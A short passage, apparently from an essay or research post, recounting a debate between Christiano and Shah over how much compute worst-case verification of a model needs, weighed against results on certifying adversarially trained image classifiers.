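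Christiano answered that if the specification took only somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should also take only somewhat more. Shah expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training, with the ratio growing as the environment became more complex. Christiano doubted that this was true in general. He argued that verification might add little to the compute needed for training if the property was easy to satisfy and the task was hard.

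The image results support Shah's concern about how demanding certification is. The specification is exact and takes almost no computation to check, yet ten minutes per image was not enough to certify most adversarially trained networks, and the networks that passed were much less accurate. But resistance to small changes is not an easy property in Christiano's sense, because ordinary training produces networks that violate it on nearly every image. Avoiding catastrophic actions might be an easier property for a model to satisfy, but nobody can measure how hard it is to certify until somebody defines it.
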